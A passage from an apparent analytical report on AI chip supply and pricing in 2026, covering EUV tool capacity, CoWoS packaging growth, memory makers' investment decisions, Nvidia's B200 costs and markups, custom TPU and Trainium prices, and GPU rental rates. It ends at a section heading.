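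Patel estimated that the industry was adding 20 to 30 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in 2026. A 200-gigawatt ceiling is roughly seven to ten times that. Even the 250–300 tools that existed in early 2026 could have made chips for 71 to 86 gigawatts a year if they had made nothing else. The total number of tools therefore can't be the limit on AI chips before 2029.

The number of new tools matters more, because most of the old ones are being used to make other chips. ASML's plans have also changed since March. ASML (2026) announced in July that it could make about 65 standard EUV tools in 2026, would add 30% to that capacity for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates* cites JPMorgan analysts for a similar 2028 figure.

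| Year | New EUV tools | AI chips that the new tools could make | Ceiling if all tools made AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 19 gigawatts a year | 90–104 gigawatts a year |
| 2027 | 85 | 24 gigawatts a year | 114–129 gigawatts a year |
| 2028 | 110 | 31 gigawatts a year | 146–160 gigawatts a year |

Suppose makers of phone and PC chips keep all the EUV tools they have now, and every new one is used for AI chips. Once the 2028 deliveries are running, probably during 2029, AI chip production could reach about 95 to 105 gigawatts a year. That is three and a half to five times the 2026 level, before counting any gain in computing power per watt. EUV supply on this scale would slow growth in chip production but not stop it.

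ASML's new plan would reach Patel's end-of-decade production rate about two years early. If ASML made 110 tools a year from 2028 onwards, there would be about 755 in 2030 instead of 705. The increase is only 7% because most of the tools in use in 2030 will be ones that ASML delivered in earlier years.

Patel thinks the obstacle in 2026 and 2027 is instead a shortage of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chipmaking tools stand, which leaves chipmakers with nowhere to put more machines. Memory makers had built no new fabs for three to four years, and Patel expects few useful ones to open before late 2027 or 2028. This fits the evidence that HBM is the most likely limit on accelerator supply in late 2026.

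ASML's latest statement suggests that tools may run short a little earlier than Patel expected. In October the company said its planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would fall short of customer demand. It was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30% increase and had begun building another large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). But chipmakers who fear a shortage have a reason to ask for more tools than they need, just as TSMC's customers have a reason to ask for too many wafers.

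### Packaging grew much faster than forecast

Forecasts based on the current bottleneck have often been too pessimistic, most clearly for CoWoS. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) reviews old chip industry forecasts, including one from August 2023 that put CoWoS capacity at about 15,000 wafers a month, rising to 25,000 to 30,000 in 2025. By January 2025, forecasters expected TSMC alone to exceed 80,000 a month by the end of that year, about three times the earlier forecast.

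That comparison uses two forecasts, one of a year-end level and the other of a figure for the whole year. Epoch AI's later estimates of actual supply imply roughly 640,000 wafers in 2025, or an average of 53,000 a month. By that measure, the 2023 forecast was too low by a factor of about two.

No single source tracks CoWoS output from year to year, but several estimates together show the trend:

| Period | CoWoS wafers a month | Kind of figure |
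|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | About 15,000 | Estimate of capacity at the time |
| 2025 average | About 53,000 | Derived from Epoch AI's estimates |
| End of 2025 | Over 80,000 | Forecast from January 2025 |
| End of 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | Analysts' forecasts |
| 2027 | 200,000 or more | Industry talk |
| 2028 | 260,000 | Reported TSMC plan |

The 2028 figure comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which translates Taiwanese technology news. If these numbers are right, capacity roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, and TSMC plans to double it again between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Growth would then slow from about 100% a year to about 40%.

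Analysts are still raising their forecasts, however. In mid-2026 the bank Mizuho raised its 2026 forecast from 120,000 wafers a month to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that outside packaging companies are expanding too. The plans for 2027 and 2028 could therefore be too low. But they are measured in wafers, not accelerators, and newer accelerators have larger packages, so fewer fit on each wafer.

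The 2023 forecasters also wrongly thought CoWoS was unlikely to remain a serious bottleneck after 2024, a mistake that partly cancelled out their first. Capacity in 2025 was two to three times what they expected, but packaging was still holding back TSMC's customers in July 2026 because demand had also grown much faster than forecast.

Packaging's growth is a poor guide to how quickly fabs can expand, because packaging is a much simpler process than printing a chip and its equipment arrives in under a year. Forecasts of memory revenue were also far too low. A model published in 2024 put 2026 sales of DRAM and NAND (the memory used for storage) at about $214 billion, while Bajarin now expects $550–570 billion. Higher prices, rather than more chips, probably account for most of that gap. Bajarin expects chip shipments across the industry to grow only 25–30% between 2025 and 2028, while the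 average price nearly triples.

### Can money shorten the wait?

A buyer who pays early gets chips sooner. According to Patel, Nvidia secured a large share of TSMC's 3 nm capacity by committing to orders well before Google and Amazon did. This shortened Nvidia's lead time and lengthened theirs. But paying early increases total supply only if it makes a supplier expand earlier or build faster.

Some spending adds capacity quickly. TSMC's contractors were working in shifts around the clock at nearly all its new plants in July 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026). Micron bought an existing fab from a Taiwanese maker of older chips, so it didn't have to construct a new building. Chipmakers are also paying ASML to speed up the machines they already own. ASML earned €3.3 billion from services and upgrades in the third quarter of 2026, more than it had forecast,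 because demand for upgrades was strong.

Making more EUV tools is much harder, even though they cost little compared with the data centres that use their chips. Patel estimates that the 3.5 tools needed for each gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion in total, while the finished data centre costs about $50 billion. The same tools then make enough chips for another gigawatt each year. If ASML doubled its prices, the cost of a gigawatt would rise by less than 2.5%, so AI companies could easily afford to pay more.

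ASML is short of parts and specialists. Each tool makes its light by hitting each droplet of tin three times with a laser, and steers that light with about 18 nearly perfect mirrors. The German company Zeiss supplies the mirrors, and Patel thinks that fewer than a thousand people there work on them. Training more people takes years. ASML's supply chain includes over ten thousand suppliers, and many of them would also have to expand.

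Memory is the best test of what customers' money can do to add capacity. In May 2026, large customers offered to fund SK Hynix's production lines and EUV tools, which The Korea Times (2026) reported was unprecedented in the memory industry. Three- to five-year supply contracts no longer seemed enough to guarantee them memory, according to TrendForce's *Big Tech Reportedly Moves In on SK hynix* (2026). A source told Asia Business Daily that SK Hynix's available capacity was "essentially zero", so the customers could only pay for lines that would open later.

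SK Hynix, though, had enough money to buy its own EUV tools. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. It planned to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity over the whole year, about half of that quarter's profit. It also announced that it would return 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from the sale of an investment.

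Customers can still help get capacity built by using their money to take on some of the risk. In an invented example that ignores interest, a memory line costs $10 billion to build and earns $18 billion over its life if the shortage lasts, but only $5 billion if demand collapses. Building the line pays off on average if the chance of a lasting shortage is above 38%.

Now suppose customers pay $3.5 billion in advance. The payment counts towards their later purchases, but SK Hynix keeps it if they stop buying. The line still earns $18 billion in the good case but now earns $8.5 billion in the bad one. Building it pays off if the chance of a lasting shortage is above 16%. The line takes as long to build as before, but the company has a reason to start sooner.

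SK Hynix was reportedly considering prepayments of 30–40% and contracts that keep prices within a set range (AllMind AI's *SK Hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms*, an automated summary of the original Reuters report). The company was wary of accepting investment in its production lines because it feared becoming dependent on individual buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desperate SK hynix customers offer to buy its EUV machines*.

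Ganglani reports that by October SK Hynix had signed long-term agreements covering more than half its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company had also brought forward the schedule for its new Yongin site by 12 years and warned that even this would not meet demand (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). Strong demand clearly persuaded the company to build earlier, but a fab that takes two years to build can't relieve a shortage in 2027, whoever pays for it.

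### Why suppliers hold back

Memory makers have good reasons to be cautious. They lost money in 2023, when prices were very low, and stopped building fabs. Patel argues that specialists could see AI's need for memory clearly by 2024, but that prices took about a year to reflect it. Memory makers then took another three to six months to start building. Much of the present shortage therefore results from decisions they made after the last glut.

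Caution also builds up along the supply chain. Patel says each company plans for a bit less than its customers ask for because it doesn't quite believe them. If three companies in a row each plan for 10% less than their customer asks for, the last one builds only 73% of what the first customer wanted. Suppliers near the end of the chain, such as the makers of parts for EUV tools, also take the longest to correct the shortfall.

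TSMC prefers steady customers for a similar reason. According to Patel, it would rather give capacity to Amazon's ordinary processors than to its Trainium accelerators, because it expects demand for processors to grow more slowly but more reliably. Offering TSMC a higher price does not address its concern about reliable demand unless the AI developer also promises to keep buying.

Suppliers had more to worry about in the second half of 2026. *SK Hynix $720bn bet meets a halved share price* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the company kept building even though its shares lost half their value after June. The shares were still down by about half in October, despite record profits, because investors feared that AI spending would slow. *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that by November the industry was discussing whether memory makers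 should support their AI customers financially, which would reverse the offers from May. A supplier that lends to its customers protects its orders for a while, but loses both the orders and the loan if the customers' investments fail.

Any cutback would take as long to affect supply as an expansion does. Fabs due to open in 2027 and 2028 will probably open even if demand weakens, because their owners have already spent much of the money. If a memory maker cancelled a new fab this winter, the lost production would start to affect supply in about 2029.

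## How far above manufacturing cost do accelerators sell?

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip released in late 2024, costs about $6,400 to make and sells for $30,000 to $40,000, roughly five to six times as much. Across all its products, Nvidia charges about four times its direct costs. Those costs include the profits of its suppliers, among them memory makers, whose profits rose sharply in 2026.

### What goes into a $6,400 chip

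The cost estimate comes from Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, which gives this breakdown:

| Item | Cost per B200 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| HBM (192 GB) | $2,900 | 45% |
| CoWoS packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | About $500 | 8% |

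The $500 is the total minus the other four items. The logic dies cost less than a third as much as the memory beside them.

Epoch AI priced the memory and the dies directly. It assumed HBM costs $14 to $17 per gigabyte, most likely $15. For the dies, it assumed a price of $17,000 per wafer and a yield of 40% to 70%, most likely 60%. A cost of $450 per working die implies about 38 working dies per wafer, enough for 19 B200s.

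TSMC doesn't publish what it charges to package a B200, so Epoch AI estimated the price from TSMC's total advanced packaging revenue. It estimated how much of that revenue came from CoWoS and how much of the CoWoS revenue came from Nvidia, then divided Nvidia's portion by 4.5 to 5.0 million Blackwell chips. It also raised Nvidia's share by up to 30%, because Nvidia's packages are large and complex and probably cost more per wafer than other customers'.

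The number of chips in that calculation may be too high. Epoch AI's sales estimates include only about 2.3 million Blackwell chips between January and late October 2025. If the packaging bill covered 3.5 million chips, packaging would cost about $1,500 per chip instead of $1,100, and the whole B200 about $6,800.

The $1,000 for lost parts depends on the packaging yield, which Epoch AI estimated at 65% to 95%. At a 79% yield, Nvidia must buy $4,800 of dies and memory to get $3,800 worth into working chips.

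Because many inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each input from its plausible range and adds up the cost of one chip. The estimated cost ranges from $5,700 to $7,300. Packaging yield is the largest source of uncertainty, since the lost parts alone could cost anywhere from $420 to $1,700.

The estimate is already somewhat out of date. Chen reported a 98% packaging yield for TSMC in May 2026. At that yield, failed packages would waste only about $80 of parts per chip, and a B200 would cost about $5,500 to make. But memory prices have risen sharply. If HBM doubled in price, a B200 would cost about $8,400 even at that yield.

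### From margins to markups

The markup ratio is 1 ÷ (1 − gross margin). When margins are high, a small change in the margin means a large change in the price:

| Gross margin | Direct cost per $1 of sales | Markup ratio | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 cents | 2.0 | |
| 71.5% | 28.5 cents | 3.5 | Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January 2027 |
| 74.8% | 25.2 cents | 4.0 | Nvidia in the quarter to October 2026 |
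| 82% | 18 cents | About 5.5 | A B200 sold for $35,000 |
| 87% | 13 cents | 7.7 | Micron in the quarter to early September 2026 |

If the cost stays the same, raising the margin from 50% to 57% raises the price by 16%, while the same seven-point increase from 75% to 82% raises it by nearly 40%.

Uncertainty about the B200's price affects the markup estimate as much as uncertainty about its cost. If the chip costs $6,400 to make, the ratio of price to cost is 4.7 at a price of $30,000 and 6.3 at $40,000. If the price is $35,000, the ratio is 4.8 at a cost of $7,300 and 6.1 at $5,700. Epoch AI summarizes the margin as around 80%, which corresponds to a price of around five times cost.

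The H100 may have had an even higher markup. *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* (Patel, Xie and Tseng, 2024) estimates its gross margin at above 85%, which means a price at least 6.7 times the cost. The two estimates come from different analysts, though, so they are weak evidence that the markup fell between generations.

### Why Nvidia's company-wide margin is lower

The 74.8% gross margin that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October 2026 corresponds to a markup ratio of 4.0, well below the B200's 5.5. The main reason is probably that Nvidia sells few chips on their own. According to Epoch AI, most Blackwell revenue comes from boards and server trays that combine the chips with other parts, and these probably have lower margins.

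In a hypothetical example, Nvidia sells a B200 for $35,000 that costs $6,400 to make, along with $6,000 worth of other parts that cost it $4,000. The bundle sells for $41,000 and costs $10,400, so its margin is 74.6%, although the margin on the chip alone is 82%.

Nvidia's other businesses can account for only a little of the gap. Its Edge Computing segment brought in $8.2 billion of the quarter's $115.8 billion in revenue (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). Even if that segment's margin were only 50%, the margin on everything else would be about 77%.

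Neither margin includes the cost of designing the chips. Epoch AI's estimate excludes research and development, software, networking and the rest of the data centre. Nvidia reports research and overheads separately as operating expenses, which came to $9.2 billion in the quarter, or 8% of revenue. Adding these to direct costs gives a total of 33 cents per dollar of sales, so Nvidia's revenue was about three times its combined costs. Much of the research money goes towards future chips, so not all of it should count as a cost of the chips on sale now.

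Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, Wraight reports. On its August earnings call, the company blamed rising memory prices and predicted a recovery to 72–73% in the financial year that starts in February 2027, after it raises its own prices and sells more of its newer products (钛媒体's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%*).

A fall of about three points in gross margin means that direct costs rise from 25.2 to 28.5 cents per dollar of sales. That adds $4.3 billion in costs on the $130 billion of revenue that Nvidia expects for the quarter. Nvidia would have to raise its prices by about 13% to return to a markup ratio of 4.0.

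### Suppliers' profits inside Nvidia's costs

The $6,400 Nvidia pays to have a B200 made includes the profits of TSMC and the memory makers, and Nvidia's markup multiplies theirs. If a supplier sells a part for twice its cost and Nvidia sells the finished product for four times what it pays for its parts, the customer pays eight times the supplier's cost for that part.

The memory maker Micron had an adjusted gross margin of 87.0% in the quarter that ended in early September 2026, up from 45.7% a year earlier, according to 财联社's *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* (2026). Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) attributes the increase to higher memory prices.

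Micron's accounts support that explanation. Its revenue rose by $43 billion in a year, from $11.3 billion to $54.2 billion, while its direct costs, calculated from the two margins, rose by only about $0.9 billion, from about $6.1 billion to $7.0 billion. Output may have grown by more than the 15% rise in costs if Micron cut its cost per gigabyte, but higher prices clearly brought in most of the extra revenue.

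Those margins cover everything Micron sells, including memory for phones and cars, so they are only a rough guide to HBM. By business unit, margins ranged from 83% in cloud memory to 90% in both core data centre products and mobile and PC products. HBM probably had lower margins than ordinary memory. 박 (2026), in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*, reports that Micron expects this gap to narrow as HBM prices rise. Micron had already signed contracts for most of its 2027 HBM output.

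Nor does Micron's 87% apply to the HBM in Epoch AI's B200 estimate, which assumes much older prices. Micron's margin of 45.7% from summer 2025 is a better match. Suppose all three memory makers earned that much on HBM, and suppose TSMC's margin on dies and packaging was 50% (an assumption for this example):

| Item | What Nvidia pays | Suppliers' direct cost |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $2,900 | $1,570 |
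| Packaging | $1,100 | $550 |
| Lost dies and memory | $1,000 | $530 |
| Logic dies | $900 | $450 |
| Other parts | $500 | $500 |
| **Total** | **$6,400** | **$3,600** |

On these assumptions, a $35,000 B200 sells for nearly ten times its suppliers' direct costs. The true ratio is higher because the makers of the other parts also earn a profit, and ASML earns one on the machines that print the chips.

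Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Its share of component costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% by the end of 2025.

Much of that increase came from putting more memory on each chip. At $15 per gigabyte, the 80 GB on an H100 costs $1,200, while the 288 GB on a B300 costs about $4,300. In 2026 the price per gigabyte also rose. Extra spending on memory in 2025 bought a lot more memory, but much of the extra spending in 2026 went to memory makers' margins.

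### What a billion dollars buys

Suppose a buyer has $1 billion to spend on B200s, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100e. The number of chips depends on what the price has to cover:

| What the $1 billion pays for | Cost per B200 | B200s | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at Nvidia's cost | $6,400 | 156,000 | 395,000 |
| Chips at the market price | $35,000 | 28,600 | 72,000 |
| A complete data centre | $68,000 | 14,600 | 37,000 |

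The last row uses Epoch AI's figure that servers make up 60% of the total cost and assumes, as in the earlier example, $6,000 of other server parts per chip. Server costs then come to $41,000 per B200, and everything else, such as buildings and power equipment, adds $27,000.

Patel's estimate of $50 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre provides a rough check. At that rate, $1 billion pays for 20 megawatts. A B200 draws up to 1.2 kilowatts, so 20 megawatts could power at most 16,700 of them, and somewhat fewer because the rest of the server also uses power. Patel's figure is for newer Rubin hardware, but it gives a similar answer.

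The $1 billion spent on the complete data centre divides up as follows:

- $420 million is Nvidia's gross profit on the chips.
- $94 million pays for making the chips.
- $88 million pays for the other server parts.
- $400 million pays for everything outside the servers.

If Nvidia sold its chips at cost, the chips would be 82% cheaper but the data centre only 42% cheaper. The same budget would then pay for about 1.7 times as many chips, if Nvidia had that many to sell. A forecaster who applies the chip's markup ratio of 5.5 to a whole data-centre budget will greatly overestimate how much more compute the buyer would get without the markup.

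### Rubin systems

Much less public information is available about the cost of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). But Nvidia did not disclose how many it shipped or their average price (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), so the price per chip can't be calculated from revenue.

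The parts list gives some idea of the cost. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) lists 72 Rubin accelerators, 36 CPUs and 36 switch chips that connect the accelerators in each rack. Each accelerator has 288 GB of HBM4. At the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumed for the B200's older memory, the HBM in one rack would cost about $310,000. The actual cost is probably higher because memory prices have risen so much.

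Each CPU in the rack also needs between 1,024 and 1,534 GB of ordinary memory, for a total of 37,000–55,000 GB. That is about two to three times the amount of HBM in the rack. A Rubin rack therefore becomes more expensive when the price of ordinary memory rises, even if long-term contracts fix the price Nvidia pays for HBM.

Rubin still needs less HBM per unit of compute. It is about 3.5 times as fast as the previous generation on 8-bit operations but has only 1.5 times as much HBM as a B200. HBM's price per gigabyte could therefore more than double before Rubin's HBM cost per H100e exceeded the B200's. This helps explain how compute can keep getting cheaper while HBM, its main component, gets more expensive.

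### TPUs and Trainium

Google and Amazon don't pay Nvidia's margin on the chips they design themselves. Epoch AI's sales data from January 2026 gives an average price for each type of chip:

| Chip | Price per chip | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1.00 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |
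| Google TPUv7 | $11,700 | 2.33 | $5,000 |
| Google TPUv6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |

Google pays about a third as much per H100-equivalent for its TPUv7 as Nvidia's customers pay for a B200. Epoch AI says Nvidia's GPUs provide less performance per dollar than some custom chips because Nvidia's margin is relatively high.

The prices also cover different things. The Nvidia prices are what outside customers pay. For the TPUs, Epoch AI estimated the cost of the parts and added Broadcom's profit margin to get the price Google pays its supplier. That price is still about twice Nvidia's cost of making a B200, which is $2,500 per H100e. The Trainium2 price is a single round number with no breakdown by component, so readers can't tell from it how much of the $4,000 is manufacturing cost.

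Google and Amazon must also pay for their own chip design and software, which Nvidia's customers pay for in the chip's price. How much this adds per chip depends on how many chips they make. Google bought about two million TPUv6e chips between January and early November 2025. If the design had cost $2 billion (an invented figure), it would add about $1,000 to each of those chips and raise the price per H100e to about $5,400, still far below the B200's. A company that needed only 100,000 chips would pay $20,000 per chip for the same design, which would make it more expensive than buying from Nvidia.

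## What sets the price when chips are scarce?

Nvidia sells its products for about four times their direct cost, and Micron sells memory for nearly eight times. Gaps this large can come from a shortage, from a lack of good substitutes, or from the cost of designing the product. Each explanation predicts something different if the market changes:

| Source of the margin | If supply catches up with demand | If a strong rival appears |
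|---|---|---|
| Scarcity rent | The margin falls | It falls only if the rival can get wafers, packaging and memory |
| Market power from software and system design | It stays high | It falls |
| Recovery of development costs | It can fall a little, because each design's cost is spread over more chips | It can fall, but not for long below what new designs cost |

Development costs explain little of Nvidia's margin. In the quarter to October 2026, its operating expenses, including research, were about a tenth of its gross profit.

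Memory makers' high margins are mostly scarcity rent. The same companies lost money during the 2023 glut, and neither Micron's research costs nor its competition changed nearly enough to explain why its gross margin almost doubled in the year to September 2026.

Nvidia's case is harder to judge. Its margin stayed near 75% in 2026 while the shortage got worse, which suggests that market power matters more than scarcity. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) argues that Nvidia's software, ecosystem and reliability give it an advantage, and that other chips cannot yet fully replace its GPUs for many workloads. The paper doesn't measure this advantage, but its survey of cloud providers offers indirect evidence. Nvidia charges most customers similar prices for GPUs, but a neocloud (a smaller company that mainly rents out GPUs) may pay twice as much as the largest cloud companies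 for the same network switch. The largest companies have engineers who can build a network from other suppliers' parts. A shortage alone wouldn't make the price depend on whether the buyer has alternatives.

Nvidia's software doesn't stop every customer from using rivals' chips, however. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had about 500,000 H100e of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at one campus at the end of 2025. Rivals' chips are also much cheaper per H100e. Nvidia may have kept its margin partly because rivals need the same scarce memory and packaging, and can't make enough chips to take many of its customers. In that case the shortage protects Nvidia's market power, and we can't fully separate the two as explanations until rivals can make as many chips as they can sell.

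### Replacement cost and usefulness

On the March 2026 podcast, Patel described two ways to value an old chip. One is by the cost of replacing it. If buyers could get as many newer chips as they wanted, nobody would pay more for an H100 than the same work would cost on a newer chip. Patel estimates that an H100 costs a cloud provider about $1.40 an hour over five years, including the server, data centre, network and staff, and might have rented for $2 an hour in 2024. He calculates that, if newer chips were freely available, the rent would fall to about $1 in 2026 because of Blackwell and to $0.70 in 2027 because of Rubin.

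The other way is to value a chip by what a model running on it can earn. When all chips are scarce, a buyer who turns down an H100 may get no chip at all. Patel says that an H100 can produce more text per hour with GPT-5.4 than it could with GPT-4, and that customers value the newer model's work more highly. An H100 can therefore be worth more now than it was three years ago.

Nishball and colleagues estimate that a GB300, a system built from B300 chips, costs about 70% more per chip to own and run than an H100, which puts its cost at around $2.40 an hour. A B300's peak 8-bit speed is 2.5 times an H100's, so the work an H100 does in an hour would cost about $0.94 on the newer chip. In their tests of AI models, the best GB300 setup produced 17 times as much text as the best H100 setup, which would bring the cost down to $0.14.

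H100s rented for $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is 3 to 21 times the replacement value, so the price reflects scarcity.

Usefulness doesn't fully explain the price either. The B300 rented for $10.85, only 3.7 times as much as the H100, although it can do far more work on some models. Some customers may be unable to get newer chips or have jobs that gain less from them.

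### How rents have changed

H100 rental prices rose 30–40% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI put the increase for GPU-hours overall at about 30% by May and thought demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for the same week in autumn, one from actual rentals and one from advertisements.

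| Date | Kind of price | H100 rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 |
| Early 2026 | Highest two- to three-year contracts Patel had seen | $2.40 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Neocloud transactions | $2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Median advertised price | $3.53 |
| Late November 2026 | Implied hourly price | $2.95 |

The autumn prices in the table are all higher than the spring ones, and $2.95 is more than twice the $1.40 it costs to provide the chip. The table mixes contract lengths and methods, so it can't give an exact growth rate.

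Rents on newer chips rose too. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports that the hourly price of a B200 rose 40% in three months, from $6.38 to $8.92, according to the index company Ornn. InternetUA's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis's index rose 20% for the same chip over the same period, from $5.52 to $6.62. The indexes draw on different data. SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* says that its index uses contract survey data only for the H100 and relies on published prices for other chips.

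These rises seem to conflict with The Information's report of unsold servers and falling rents in late November. Some very high rents may have come down while the average held up. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. Even the lower price is above Ornn's figure for the B200 and close to EconoTimes' figure for the B300.

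New US restrictions on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies also freed some capacity. Ornn saw hourly rents fall slightly when the restrictions began, but described the drop as a one-off. According to InternetUA, the head of one neocloud said about a gigawatt might return to the market. That is 3–5% of the 20–30 gigawatts the industry was adding in 2026, so it could ease the shortage for a while but would not end it.

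Higher costs explain only part of the rise in rents. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* that the neocloud CoreWeave pays 7% interest on most of its debt, while buyers of its new bonds want 15–16%. Repaying $1 billion over five years costs about $244 million a year at 7% and $298 million at 15%, or 22% more. If we assume for this example that $1.10 of the H100's $1.40 hourly cost pays for equipment and buildings, the higher rate adds about 24 cents an hour. The rent has risen by much more than that since October 2025.

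### Rising rents and falling token prices

Developers charge customers by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices fell sharply in 2026 while GPU rents rose. This looks odd if rents depend on what a chip can earn.

A chip's earnings depend on how many tokens it produces and on their price. If the price halves but better software triples the output, the chip earns 50% more per hour. Nishball and colleagues found that software improvements alone raised a B300's output on one model from about 1,000 tokens a second to 14,000. Rents can therefore rise while token prices fall, as long as customers buy enough of the extra tokens.

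Phillips also reports that businesses' use of AI surged but their spending growth slowed sharply. An economist at Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, said the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most because cheap models could do much of their work. If customers' spending grows more slowly than the number of chips, the average chip earns less, and rents should eventually fall. The rent indexes showed no such fall by early December, but long contracts and investors' money can delay it.

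### Prices for short and long contracts

Rents also depend heavily on how long the customer commits. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compares what data-centre companies earn per megawatt of capacity:

| Length of contract | Yearly revenue per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Three to six months | About $40 million |
| Three years | Over $20 million |
| Five years | $9.7–18.7 million |
| *Cost of building, spread over five years* | *$8.6–11.4 million* |

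Prices for short contracts reflect what the chips can earn during the shortage. Prices for five-year contracts are much closer to the cost of building more capacity, which suggests that cloud providers expect the shortage to ease. Suppose a provider could earn $40 million per megawatt in the first year but accepts $18.5 million a year for five years. Ignoring interest and risk, the five-year contract makes sense only if the provider expects rents to average about $13 million or less over the other four years, about a third of the first year's level.

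This overstates the expected fall, because providers also accept less in exchange for a guaranteed income, and some of the five-year contracts may date from before rents rose. The pattern also has exceptions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some buyers were paying more than the current hourly rate to secure capacity for later, presumably because they expected the shortage to get worse.

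### Do Nvidia and TSMC charge too little?

In May 2026 Nishball and colleagues argued that Nvidia and TSMC were charging much less than customers would pay. Memory prices had risen sixfold in a year and H100 rents on one-year contracts by 40%, but neither company had raised its own prices much. They estimated that a complete Rubin system costs $38.10 per watt, only 2% more than the $37.40 for a GB300 system, although it does more than twice as much computing per watt. A buyer gets about twice the compute per dollar. In earlier generations, sellers had usually kept more of the gain by raising the price per watt.

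Current rents support the argument. At $8.92 an hour, a B200 rented continuously brings in about $78,000 a year, more than twice Nvidia's price for the chip. CFi.CN says a cloud provider can recover its investment in about nine months. This applies only to chips rented at the current hourly rate, and a provider may earn less than half as much on a five-year contract.

Nishball and colleagues suggest Nvidia could make more money from the ordinary memory in a Rubin rack, because customers can buy it separately. They assume this memory costs Nvidia about $10 per gigabyte and suggest a 60% gross margin, which would make the price $25 per gigabyte. A rack holds 37,000–55,000 GB, so the memory alone would cost the buyer $0.9–1.4 million.

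Antitrust law is one possible reason for Nvidia's restraint. Nishball and colleagues say that Nvidia can more freely charge customers different prices for memory than for GPUs, because its position in GPUs is an antitrust concern. That may explain why GPU prices are so uniform, but it does little to explain why they aren't all higher. Regulators already have reason to look at a company with Nvidia's market share and 75% margin, and raising prices by 10% or 20% for everyone would not obviously give them more reason.

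Nvidia may also be avoiding a large price rise because it wants customers to keep buying after the shortage ends, and a large rise would encourage them to develop their own chips. But Google and Amazon have developed their own anyway, and memory makers raised prices steeply despite having long-standing customers too. Memory buyers may tolerate this better because memory prices have always risen and fallen, while a company that designs its software and data centres around Nvidia's systems is making a longer commitment.

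Nishball and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that both companies misjudged the market. They call TSMC's pricing a strategic error and think Nvidia still assumed that customers would pay less for each unit of compute over time.

Later events partly support Nishball and colleagues. In August Nvidia said it would raise prices, and in October TSMC was reportedly considering raising CoWoS prices. But they also predicted that competition would not erode AI developers' margins, because no developer had enough compute to serve the whole market. By November Phillips was reporting a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. If margins fall, developers have less money to pay higher chip prices. Nvidia has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers, according to CFi.CN. If its customers need that much support, Nvidia may have less room to raise prices than the hourly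 rents suggest.

### What happens when the price is too low

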